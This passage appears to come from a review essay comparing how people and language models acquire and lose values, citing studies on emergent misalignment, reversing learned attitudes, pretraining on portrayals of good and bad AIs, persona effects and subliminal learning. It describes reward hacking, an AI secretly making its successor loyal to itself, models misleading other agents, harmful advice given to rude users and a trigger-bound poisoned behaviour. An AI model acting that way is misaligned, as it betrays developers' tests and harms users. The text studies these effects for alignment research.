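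Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the problem evidently remained, though he was making a general observation rather than reporting an experiment on explanations.

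### Accepting a reason without generalising from it

If a model generalises from the reasons it accepts, changing those reasons should change how it generalises. Jose and Stastny tested this with reward hacking, a habit that can make a model broadly misaligned. They tried to teach the model in advance that this cheating is acceptable, instead of using an inoculation prompt. To do this, they trained the Llama model on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

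The model appeared to accept the explanation. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, applied it in related tasks and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. The researchers then rewarded both models for passing tests they could cheat on. If the trained model had generalised from its stated belief, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it misaligned in other ways.

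The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than the model trained without them. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt but no documents scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and misalignment that the model already had from pretraining. This would resemble the example of the sunscreen bottles with pictures of skin cancer. A document arguing that reward hacking is harmless has to discuss the fear that it is harmful, and one of their documents opens with a famous case of an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. The model's stated opinion would then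 depend on what the documents claim about reward hacking, while its generalisation from later training would depend on their pairing of reward hacking with misalignment.

The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and there are others. The documents made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat, perhaps because it came to see itself as an AI that holds a bad belief, but leaving that test out didn't change the main result. The documents may also have been too few to overcome what the model had learned in pretraining, or too general to cover the particular ways of cheating it later learned. The experiment used only one model and one set of coding problems.

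Explanations may have worked for cheese but failed for cheating because of what the model already associated with each. Most models have no strong associations with a taste for cream cheese, so documents can supply almost any explanation for it. Pretraining had probably already linked cheating with bad character. If so, an explanation could change what the model said about cheating without changing what it learned from doing it.

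## How can a learned value be reversed, and what does reversal reveal?

An association should weaken when the learner's experience changes, and a belief when the learner gets a reason to think it false. Trying to undo a value can therefore show how the learner acquired it. For example, Jose and Stastny's documents changed what a model said about cheating, but apparently not what it associated with cheating.

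Researchers try to reverse a learned value in three main ways. Counterconditioning pairs the conditioned stimulus (CS) with an unconditioned stimulus (US) of the opposite valence. Refutation gives the learner a statement that contradicts what it learned earlier. Revaluation changes how good or bad the US is and leaves the CS alone. In the first two tests below, suppose a learner has read many articles saying that Orvane commits fraud. In the third, suppose the articles connected Orvane with an admired banker called Dane.

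| Test | What the learner reads next | A learner of pairings | A learner of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterconditioning | Many articles that mention Orvane and children's hospitals | Likes Orvane more with each article, even if Orvane is trying to close the hospitals | Likes Orvane more only if it helps the hospitals |
| Refutation | A court finds that a rival invented the fraud | Changes little, or likes Orvane slightly less after seeing it with "fraud" again | Drops the accusation at once, if it trusts the court |
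| Revaluation | Dane turns out to be a criminal | Likes Orvane less if the link runs to Dane; changes nothing if it runs to the good feeling | Likes Orvane less if Dane runs it and more if Dane tried to ruin it, provided it thinks the matter through again |

*A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers, 2017) describes the strict associative view, in which only repeated experience can change an association. On this view, if a single statement changes an attitude, the attitude wasn't an association. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's less strict APE model, affirming a statement can form a new link that competes with the old one.

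### Attitudes that are easier to create than to undo

In *Easier Done Than Undone*, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) first tested how little it takes to create an implicit attitude. They invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants did 240 trials in which an adjective such as "benevolent" or "barbaric" flashed just before a tribe member's name. Others only read an instruction to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and law-abiding and the other violent and lawless. The two groups showed about equally strong preferences on the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

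The groups contained only 10 and 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. But a second experiment with 64 students gave a similar result. The students first learned from a story and 240 trials to prefer one of two other tribes. Telling them to suppose that the Niffites and Luupites were equivalent to these tribes then transferred the preference about as well as repeating the training with the new names.

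Undoing a preference was much harder. The researchers trained 48 students with the story and the trials, then told half of them that a programming error had swapped the tribes' descriptions. These students reversed their ratings when asked to suppose the opposite of what they had learned, but on the IAT they still preferred the tribe first described to them as good.

Another 48 students learned about the tribes only from the story, in which one tribe massacres its peaceful neighbours. A third of them then supposed that the tribes had exchanged characters. Another third read a longer and more vivid story in which the aggressors became democrats and their former victims turned to terrorism. Both groups reversed their ratings, but neither reversed its preference on the IAT. The supposition weakened the preference somewhat, while the long story didn't weaken it at all. (Stammers describes this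 as a failure of counterconditioning trials, but the students read a second story and saw no new pairings.)

Resistance to change doesn't show that people learned an attitude from pairings. In the last experiment, the original attitude came from a story, and it was still hard to undo. These results are nevertheless often taken as a sign of associations, because the students' opinions changed and their spontaneous reactions didn't.

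The students may also have had reasons to keep some of their first impression. A tribe that reforms after a massacre still committed the massacre, so someone who believes both stories could reasonably have mixed feelings. The news of a programming error gave the students nothing new to think about either tribe. Wyer, in *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, used the same materials and found that people did revise their implicit evaluations when they could reassess the original evidence.

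### Which statements change an implicit attitude?

*How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?* (Mann, Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) describes an experiment by Hu, Gawronski and Balas in which people first saw ten pairings with good or bad pictures. Ten opposite pairings then reversed both people's ratings and their implicit evaluations. An instruction that opposite pairings were coming reversed only the ratings, as the APE model predicts. In a similar study by Gast and De Houwer, the instruction weakened implicit evaluations without reversing them.

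Mann and colleagues suspected that such instructions fail because they say so little about the CS. They showed people a photograph of a man ten times, each time with a recording of a human scream, and a photograph of another man ten times in silence. Then they told some participants that the first man had run into a burning house to save a baby. Negative IAT scores mean that people preferred the man shown in silence:

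| What people read after the screams | Participants | IAT before | IAT after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something neutral, such as how the man takes the bus | 364 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| He saved a baby from a fire | 379 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| He has devoted his career to helping people or animals | 474 | −0.23 | 0.05 |

After people had come to dislike a man through pairings with a scream, a few sentences removed the dislike, and in a further experiment the improvement was still there a day later. Asking people to suppose that the other man in the experiment had been paired with the screams instead made no detectable difference. Both messages were statements, so their form can't explain the different results. The successful ones gave people a strong reason to think well of the man.

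This is a serious problem for the strict theory that Stammers describes, but less so for a theory with two kinds of learning. The final scores were barely above zero even though the man was a hero, which is consistent with a lasting negative association from the screams partly cancelling a good opinion of him. The original dislike was also mild, and ten recorded screams may be weak evidence against anyone and easy to outweigh.

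People can overturn a strong first impression if new information changes what the old information means. In the seven experiments in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (Mann and Ferguson, 2015), people formed a bad impression of a man and then fully reversed it, even on implicit measures. Mann's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, which has the same title, explains how. Participants read that the man had broken into his neighbours' homes and damaged them. Some then learned that the houses had been on fire and he was looking for trapped children. Others learned instead that he had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby. People rated the two rescues as equally good, but the subway rescue shifted implicit evaluations much less and didn't reverse them.

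An associative learner should treat the two rescues alike, since both connect the man with something equally admirable. But the fire also explains the break-ins, and people who said that it changed the meaning of the earlier story changed their implicit evaluations more. This is some of the clearest evidence that implicit attitudes can depend on reasoning, though it concerns an impression that came from a story. When Mann and colleagues repeated the comparison with screams, an explanation (the man was a counsellor who sought out victims of violence) worked no better than an unrelated good deed. Perhaps people had drawn too few conclusions from the screams to have much to reinterpret.

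Reinterpretation may also leave other reactions in place. In two experiments reported in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022) found that learning of a good reason for a harmful act reversed people's implicit evaluations of the person who did it, but people still linked that person with threat. A lingering association would explain this, but so would a sensible belief that someone who hurts people for good reasons can still hurt people. *Did he or didn't he?* tested simple retractions instead. People read claims about a man's behaviour and then saw some of them withdrawn, and the evidence that the withdrawn claims still affected their impressions was mixed.

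How fast an attitude changes also depends on the content of the new information. Mann and colleagues describe a study in which Rydell and others gave people 100 descriptions of good or bad behaviour by a man called Bob, followed by up to 100 descriptions of the opposite. Stated opinions changed quickly, while implicit evaluations shifted gradually as the number of new descriptions grew, as they would if a link were slowly weakening. Cone and Ferguson later overturned a good impression of Bob with one sentence describing an extremely bad act, which shouldn't be possible if the link needs dozens of repetitions to change.

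### An attitude split that did not replicate

For years the best-known evidence of separate implicit and explicit attitudes came from an experiment that Rydell and colleagues published in 2006. People read about a man who behaved well, while negative words flashed on the screen too briefly to read. They said they liked him, but their IAT scores were negative. When the researchers later reversed both the behaviour and the flashed words, people said they disliked him, but their IAT scores became positive. People seemed to form and change two attitudes to the same man independently, one through claims about him and the other through pairings they didn't notice.

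Other researchers couldn't reproduce it. In 2018 Heycke, Haaf and Stahl published two registered replications, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, and the implicit measures didn't follow the flashed words in either one. *Of Two Minds*, a later registered replication, tested 593 people in four countries and three languages, with words flashed for between 13 and 27 milliseconds. It found "overwhelming evidence against the dissociation" and concluded that the original effect consistently fails to replicate.

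The failed replications remove the strongest evidence that unnoticed pairings can give someone an attitude opposed to their opinion. They don't affect the findings of Gregg and colleagues, because the students they tested knew what they had learned about the tribes. The failed replications are also consistent with links that form only when people notice the pairing.

### Removing the pairing, reversing it, or changing the US

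In extinction, researchers try to weaken a like or dislike by showing the conditioned stimulus (CS) without the unconditioned stimulus (US) it was paired with. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that many studies found little or no change after extinction. A meta-analysis found that the effects of pairings shrink but remain substantial. Counterconditioning, which pairs the CS with a US of the opposite valence, works better. People's ratings of the CS typically match the valence of the first US after the first phase and that of the opposite US after the second.

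In their own seven experiments, with 1,071 participants, Hughes and colleagues created likes and dislikes less directly. For example, people pressed a key when they saw an appetising or disgusting food, and an unfamiliar brand name then appeared. Extinction and counterconditioning mostly failed to change the resulting evaluations, although one version that swapped good foods for bad ones succeeded. So counterconditioning can fail even when the new experience directly opposes the old.

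The results of extinction and counterconditioning don't favour either the associative or the propositional theory. Extinction leaves a link unused without building an opposite one, and, as De Houwer points out, it doesn't make the belief in the earlier pairings false. Counterconditioning gives an associative learner new pairings and a propositional learner new evidence, so the learned value should change in both.

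Revaluation is more informative because the learner gets no new experience of the CS. In *Changing likes and dislikes through the back door* (2009), Walther, Gawronski and colleagues paired neutral items (CSs) with liked or disliked ones (USs), then changed how people felt about the USs. Evaluations of the CSs changed too, both in ratings and on an unobtrusive measure. The change lasted, and it was larger when a good US turned bad than when a bad US turned good. It didn't depend on whether people could remember the information that had changed their view of the US.

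Walther and colleagues conclude that the CS becomes linked to the US itself, not just to the feeling that the US causes. The result is evidence against the idea that people store only a feeling or a finished conclusion about the CS. But someone who believed that two people seen together are probably alike could also revise their opinion of one after bad news about the other. To tell a link from a belief, the experiment needs to state a relation between the CS and the US for which the two would lead to different opinions, as with the company that Dane tried to ruin.

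### How quickly retraining reverses a model's values

Researchers can retrain a model's values on thousands of chosen examples, which they usually can't do with a person. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and finetuned it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce its rate of misaligned answers to zero. Harmless examples from other subjects also worked.

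Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to cause the problem, so 120 is remarkably few to reverse it. If the insecure code had built up an association between assistants and harm one example at a time, 120 good examples should have removed only a little of it. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on personas. They found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a toxic character and largely controls the misalignment. Training on bad answers makes the pattern more active, and training on good ones suppresses it. The model would then be switching between characters it had already learned, without relearning right and wrong.

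A score of zero on the usual test questions doesn't prove the bad behaviour is gone, though. Dubiński and colleagues' model, trained partly on poisonous recipes, seemed harmless except when a prompt mentioned fishing. A small amount of benign training might similarly suppress a trait in ordinary conversations but leave it intact in situations like those in which the model learned it.

The 120 examples also had an advantage, because they pushed the model back towards the way it had behaved before. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models generally tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to a spring. Their argument treats training as a form of compression, in which a model that predicts a dataset well can store it in fewer bits. Under simplifying assumptions, when further training disturbs the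 model, how well it fits each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

change in fit to alignment data / change in fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model should lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The exact ratio depends on idealisations that real models don't satisfy, so the experiments matter more. Ji and colleagues finetuned models to write positive film reviews, then negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews lost this behaviour faster at first, then changed much more slowly once they were close to their original behaviour. The researchers found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models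 with more pretraining.

This result is unexpected under any simple theory in which practice strengthens a value. More positive reviews should have produced a stronger link or a firmer belief, and either should have taken longer to undo. The result suggests that finetuning can change a model's behaviour a lot without making the new behaviour stable.

Elasticity also makes slow reversal hard to interpret. A model that has learned to approve of fraud should quickly go back to condemning it, because most of the pretraining text about fraud condemns it. A model that has learned to dislike Orvane has no earlier opinion of Orvane to return to, so its dislike might last longer even if the training was no stronger. How easily a value can be reversed may therefore depend mostly on what the model learned before, and little on whether it learned the value from pairings or from claims.

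### Corrections and the words they repeat

Correcting a false claim through training is difficult because a correction usually repeats the claim. "Orvane did not commit fraud" trains the model to predict "fraud" soon after "Orvane", and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the word "not" may do little to counter this. The closest thing to a large test of corrections comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put warnings at the top of false documents. The warnings mostly failed, but a correction that comes later, in text that doesn't also assert the claim, might work better.

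Human results suggest a more promising wording. In Mann and Ferguson's experiments, people changed their minds when new information gave a different account of the same events. The equivalent for Orvane would be "A rival called Velm committed the fraud, and Orvane's engineers exposed it." To predict that sentence well, a model has to learn a new fact rather than just suppress an old claim, and every later article about Velm's trial can build on that fact. The sentence also pairs Orvane with fraud, so a model that rated Orvane more favorably after training on it would have learned from how the sentence relates the two.

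### Can a model join two facts it learned separately?

Revaluation looks like an ideal test for models, since an experimenter can change the US without mentioning the CS at all. Suppose that a model trains on articles stating that Orvane is run by Dane, and later on different articles stating that Dane is a criminal. If someone asks for its opinion of Orvane, the model has to take two steps:

1. Retrieve from its weights that Dane runs Orvane.
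2. Retrieve from its weights that Dane is a criminal, and judge Orvane accordingly.

Nothing in training teaches the model that a criminal runs Orvane. The articles about Dane's crimes never mention Orvane, so the loss on them doesn't directly train the model to change its predictions about Orvane. The model has to connect the facts when it answers. It can do this easily if both articles are in its prompt, or if it has room to write "Orvane is run by Dane, and Dane is a criminal". Without written reasoning, it has to complete both steps inside the network before it produces the first word of its answer.

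Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) tested this with neutral facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They finetuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts about invented people, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them in written reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, and neither was the probability they assigned to the right answer. They did better when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when one was a real fact they knew from pretraining.

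One likely reason is the order of a network's layers. A transformer processes each token from the lowest layer to the highest. If it identifies Orvane's boss as Dane in a middle layer, but Dane's crimes are stored only in lower layers, it has already passed the layers where it could look them up. Facts that appeared many times in pretraining may be available in more layers.

Models don't always fail this way. Zhang and colleagues' models answered most two-step questions about invented capitals correctly after training on indirect references to the facts, but fewer than half after training on plain statements. The way a text presents a fact evidently affects whether a model can combine it with others. All of these models are also old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may do better.

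For values, this means that a failed revaluation shows very little on its own. If the model still likes Orvane after learning about Dane's crimes, it may have linked Orvane directly to something good, stored the conclusion that Orvane is good, or failed to connect the two facts. Asking the model whether Orvane's boss is a criminal, without letting it write out its reasoning, would help rule out the last possibility. The training text should also name Orvane before Dane, because of the reversal curse. A chain of associations needs the same two steps, from Orvane to Dane and from Dane to crime, so a failure to connect the facts doesn't favor either theory.

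Success would be more informative if it depended on how Dane is related to the company. A model that came to dislike the company Dane runs and like the company Dane tried to ruin could not have relied on links alone. Evaluations might also be easier to shift than exact answers, because judging Orvane requires only a faint indication that something about its boss is bad, while naming a birthplace requires finding one city among thousands.

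### Telling a stubborn belief from a strong association

People tend to read slow reversal as a sign of association, because beliefs are supposed to change as soon as the evidence does. But a careful reasoner with a lot of evidence should also change slowly. Suppose that a reader starts with no opinion of Orvane, and that each independent report of fraud doubles the odds that the company is crooked. After ten reports the odds are 1,024 to 1. Five equally convincing reports of honest dealing halve them five times:

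1,024 / 2⁵ = 32, so the odds are still 32 to 1 that Orvane is crooked

A learner of pairings might have a link that gains one unit of strength from each bad report and loses one from each good report. After the same fifteen reports, ten bad and five good, the link's strength is 10 − 5 = 5. The reasoner's odds are 2⁵ to 1, and the exponent equals the link's strength. The two learners have followed the same curve, so measuring their speed could not tell them apart.

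The reasoner and the link give different results when a court finds that a single rival wrote all ten reports of fraud. The reasoner should discard all ten, which leaves the five good reports and odds of 32 to 1 that Orvane is honest. The link stays at 5, or rises to 6 because news of the verdict mentions Orvane and fraud together again. For this reason, Mann and Ferguson's experiment with the burning houses is better evidence than the speed of reversals, however many are measured. In that experiment, one fact changed the meaning of everything people had already read, and their implicit evaluations changed too.

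Incomplete reversal is ambiguous in the same way. If a model still rates Orvane slightly below its rivals after long retraining on good news, it might have kept a link or a suspicion. The direction of the remaining error would help distinguish the two if the original text contained a pairing and a claim that disagreed. For example, a model could first learn that Orvane prevents fraud, and then learn that the company never had anything to do with fraud. A model that kept some of the old belief would rate Orvane a little too highly, while one that kept a link to fraud would rate it a little too low.

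## Can a model acquire values from text that does not endorse them?

A newspaper report of a fraud trial may describe how accountants forged invoices and lied to auditors without recommending either, and novels, safety warnings and history books also describe bad conduct this way. A language model learns from all of these texts by predicting the next word. To predict the trial report well, it has to assign high probability to words that describe the accountants lying, regardless of whether the reporter approves of lying.

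Text about AI is a special case, because a chatbot's developers tell it that it is an AI. Its training data includes films in which computers turn on their makers and research papers warning that AIs may deceive their developers. If a model learns from this text how AIs behave and then behaves that way, the warnings help cause the behavior they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

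### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final stage called midtraining. They left this text unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with documents that portrayed robots or similar beings negatively, and replaced them with other web text. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus a small share (about 1%) of machine-written documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving, and the other's showed them behaving well.

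The test had 4,174 questions, each of which addressed the model as an AI and offered it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts, and for these the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, which turns them into chatbots, when given a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

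| Text about AI | Related questions | Held-out questions | Related, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

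Including the documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the held-out questions. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model may have had no preference for misbehaving. But adding such documents late in training, using about a tenth as many tokens, raised the rate to 67% or 74%. The rate rose almost as much on the held-out questions. Guessing can't explain these results, so portrayals of bad AIs can make a model more likely to choose misaligned actions.

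After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. In most settings of an OpenAI follow-up, documents about misaligned AIs improved behaviour as much as documents about aligned ones. Either kind may teach a model what misalignment is, a distinction that later training can then use. However, the models trained on the documents late in training stayed worse than the baseline, so the benefit is not reliable. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

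The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, and it lasted. Misaligned choices did not return to their earlier level when the researchers trained the finished chatbots on another 1.9 million ordinary conversations, although Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity would predict some return. But these documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

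### A link, a belief or a character

One explanation is that the model learns to associate "AI" with bad acts, so a prompt that mentions an AI makes deception or sabotage a more likely continuation. Another is that the model comes to believe that AIs deceive people, is told that it is an AI, and concludes that it would deceive people too. A third is that reading about treacherous AIs changes the persona that the model expects an AI assistant to have. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that identifying the speaker makes the text easier to predict.

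All three explanations predict that bad portrayals do harm and that filtering them out helps, so the documents about good AIs are more informative. These documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so they pair AI with deception much as "Orvane prevents fraud" pairs Orvane with fraud. If the model had learned only this pairing, it should have become worse, but the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%.

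This doesn't rule out associative links, because the documents also pair AI with good acts. The aligned option in the test questions is often to report to human overseers or flag a concern. A strong link between "AI" and "report" could therefore improve the scores, even on held-out questions, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) provides better evidence about beliefs. The study trained copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of documents about people who use chatbots. The sets described the same tasks but gave the users different motives. In one set, for example, researchers used AI to survey a field to benefit the public, and in another they did so to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The documents presented the motive as an established finding or took it for granted.

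The copy that read about exploitative users became suspicious of people. In a game where a player can send up to $10 to someone who may send some back, it sent $0.08 on average to a person with a record of returning little. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided what came back. A link between the game and losing money would apply to both, so the model seems to have learned something about people's intentions. (A second model, OLMo, also sent more to the device, but so did its copy trained on helpful users, which makes that result less clear.)

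Kumar and colleagues also tested whether gloomy text alone would make a model suspicious of users. They trained other copies on emotional accounts of people's good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. When these copies described what a user was thinking, they portrayed the user as manipulative in about 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the copy trained on text about exploitation. A simple association between people and bad feelings should have produced a higher rate.

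The suspicious model also behaved badly, although its documents were about users. In a simulation where five agents share a lake, it planned in every run to mislead the other four, and none of the 15 groups kept its fish stock going for 12 months. The model may have expected exploitation and decided to exploit others first, or it may have taken on the character of the people it had read about. Kumar and colleagues tested the second possibility by limiting how far the model's internal activity drifted from its usual assistant persona. This barely changed its beliefs or the money it sent, but they don't report the same test for the fishing simulation.

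They then trained another copy on the documents about misaligned AIs from Tice and colleagues. It accepted the claims about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time and hardly ever planned to mislead the other agents, though 10 of its 15 groups still ran out of fish. So what the model learned depended on whom the documents were about, rather than both sets simply making it worse in the same general way.

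A model's belief about how it behaves may still have little influence on what it does. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. They then finetuned it on 8,192 choices in which following the charter and maximising profit meant picking the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that put profit above the charter cut this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

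The charter documents raised compliance with two rules that the finetuning never demonstrated from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced scenes of dispatchers following those rules with general descriptions of such conduct. Scenes therefore seem to teach a model something that general descriptions don't, which is a reason to worry about vivid accounts of bad conduct.

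### Learning from human characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on stories about people can have a large effect on its behavior. The effect should be small if models misbehave because they believe that AIs do. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs didn't have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

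In another experiment, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, imitated helpful characters more than dismissive ones. It read stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. The model then showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The researchers also swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit instead.

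This supports the persona explanation, because the model's behavior depends on which character it is playing. As background, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits appear very early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to steer the finished chatbot.

It seems the stories attached a new habit to helpful characters in general, and the chatbot acquired it because it resembles them. The model doesn't seem to have switched to a character it already knew, since no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something, and the chatbot otherwise remained a helpful AI. This is closer to MINERVA 2, a model of human memory in which an episode has more influence the more it resembles the present situation. But the chatbot resembles the characters in disposition, so counting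 shared words wouldn't be enough to detect the similarity.

The results of personality tests that Tice and colleagues gave their models are also evidence against a complete change of character. Documents portraying good and bad AIs had little effect on traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The documents about good AIs lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the difference between models.

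A belief learned in one role can partly carry over to another. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned beliefs about themselves, such as that they were worthless, while playing an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The models still favoured these beliefs when they answered as an assistant or without an assigned role, but the shift was 44–88% as large as in the original role. What they learned seems to be only partly tied to the role.

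### The same act with a different attitude

None of this shows whether a writer's condemnation of the conduct matters. The documents in Tice and colleagues' study described an action and explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so a document about a misbehaving AI contained both a bad act and reasons for it. The model could have learned from either. A clean test would keep the act and its consequences the same and change only whether the writer approves or disapproves. The failure of warnings on false documents suggests that disapproval might have little effect, but those warnings came at the top of the documents, while a narrator can condemn an act as it happens.

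The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes fairly close to testing this. The researchers generated conversations in which someone gives advice, either about spreadsheets or to a person in distress, then added narration that hinted at how the helper felt about the task. In one story, the helper's fingers reach eagerly for the keyboard, and in another they pause as if the air had turned thick. The helper never mentions liking or disliking the work, and the advice is good in both versions.

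After finetuning on 4,000 stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose between pairs of tasks. The percentages show how often it preferred the spreadsheet to the emotional support, and how often it preferred a logic puzzle to finding comforting films or books, a choice that never came up in the stories:

| Narration in the stories | Chose the spreadsheet | Chose the logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
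| No particular attitude | 43 | 36 |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

The attitude in the narration changed what the model chose, even though the characters did the same work equally well. A model that learned only from the depicted acts would have made the same choices after either set of stories. But the result doesn't favour propositional learning over associative learning. Hints of reluctance pair spreadsheets with unpleasant feelings, so a model that learned by association would also come to avoid spreadsheets.

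The attitude also belonged to the character, not the narrator, and concerned a taste. When a story depicts bad conduct, the character and the narrator may have conflicting attitudes toward it. For example, the narrator might despise a swindler who enjoys his work. A model that adopts the attitudes of characters would then learn a positive attitude toward swindling.

In another experiment in the same study, the stories reported moral views without taking sides. In every story, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. The researchers gave these characters mugs, sweatshirts or diplomas from different universities. When characters with items from elite universities such as Yale defended future generations and those with items from less prestigious ones defended the present, 54.8% of GPT-4.1's answers to open questions favoured the future.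 The figure was 21.1% when the researchers reversed the universities and 27.5% when they assigned them at random.

Both views appeared in all three sets of stories, so the model's own view depended on which characters held which view. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model represents its assistant character as similar to people from elite universities. Deference to prestigious sources is another possible explanation, but Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference to which false facts a model believed. Both studies can be right, because the source helped to predict the claim in these stories but not in Slocum and colleagues' documents.

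### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can even acquire a preference from text that never mentions what the preference is about. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure and repeat it with smaller open models:

1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, such as wolves.
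2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They finetune another copy, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, without the prompt about wolves.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before finetuning and in up to 50.4% afterwards. When a system prompt called the model ChatGPT during both finetuning and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

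Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally depends on the teacher and the student having the same starting model. A toy example with two weights shows why. Suppose that in both models

number score = w₁ + w₂

wolf score = w₂

and that learning to love wolves has raised the teacher's w₂ by 1. Its number score has also risen by 1. A student trained to match that number score doesn't know which weight the teacher changed, so training raises both of its weights by 0.5. Its wolf score therefore rises by 0.5, although no wolf appeared in the data. In a student with a different starting model, the number score might depend on w₁ and w₃, and the same training would leave w₂ alone. (The teacher's weights change here, as they would if the researchers had finetuned it. A teacher that only has a prompt keeps its weights, so the example explains that case less directly.)

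The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The preference passed to the student only when this set was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they finetuned all the weights. The model that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt it had seen in training. Switching off the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt largely removed the effect. OpenAI's models show subliminal learning reliably, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works, so it's unclear whether they are an exception.

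Subliminal learning doesn't fit the psychologists' definition of evaluative conditioning, because nothing pairs wolves with anything good. It isn't propositional either, since the numbers contain no statements about wolves. The student's preference does become tied to a cue, the word "Qwen", much as the effects of inoculation can become tied to the wording of an instruction. That tie is a kind of association, but it only explains when the preference appears. The preference itself comes from connections between numbers and wolves that already existed in the shared starting model. This seems to be a third kind of learning, and it has no obvious counterpart in people, because human students and teachers don't start out with identical brains.

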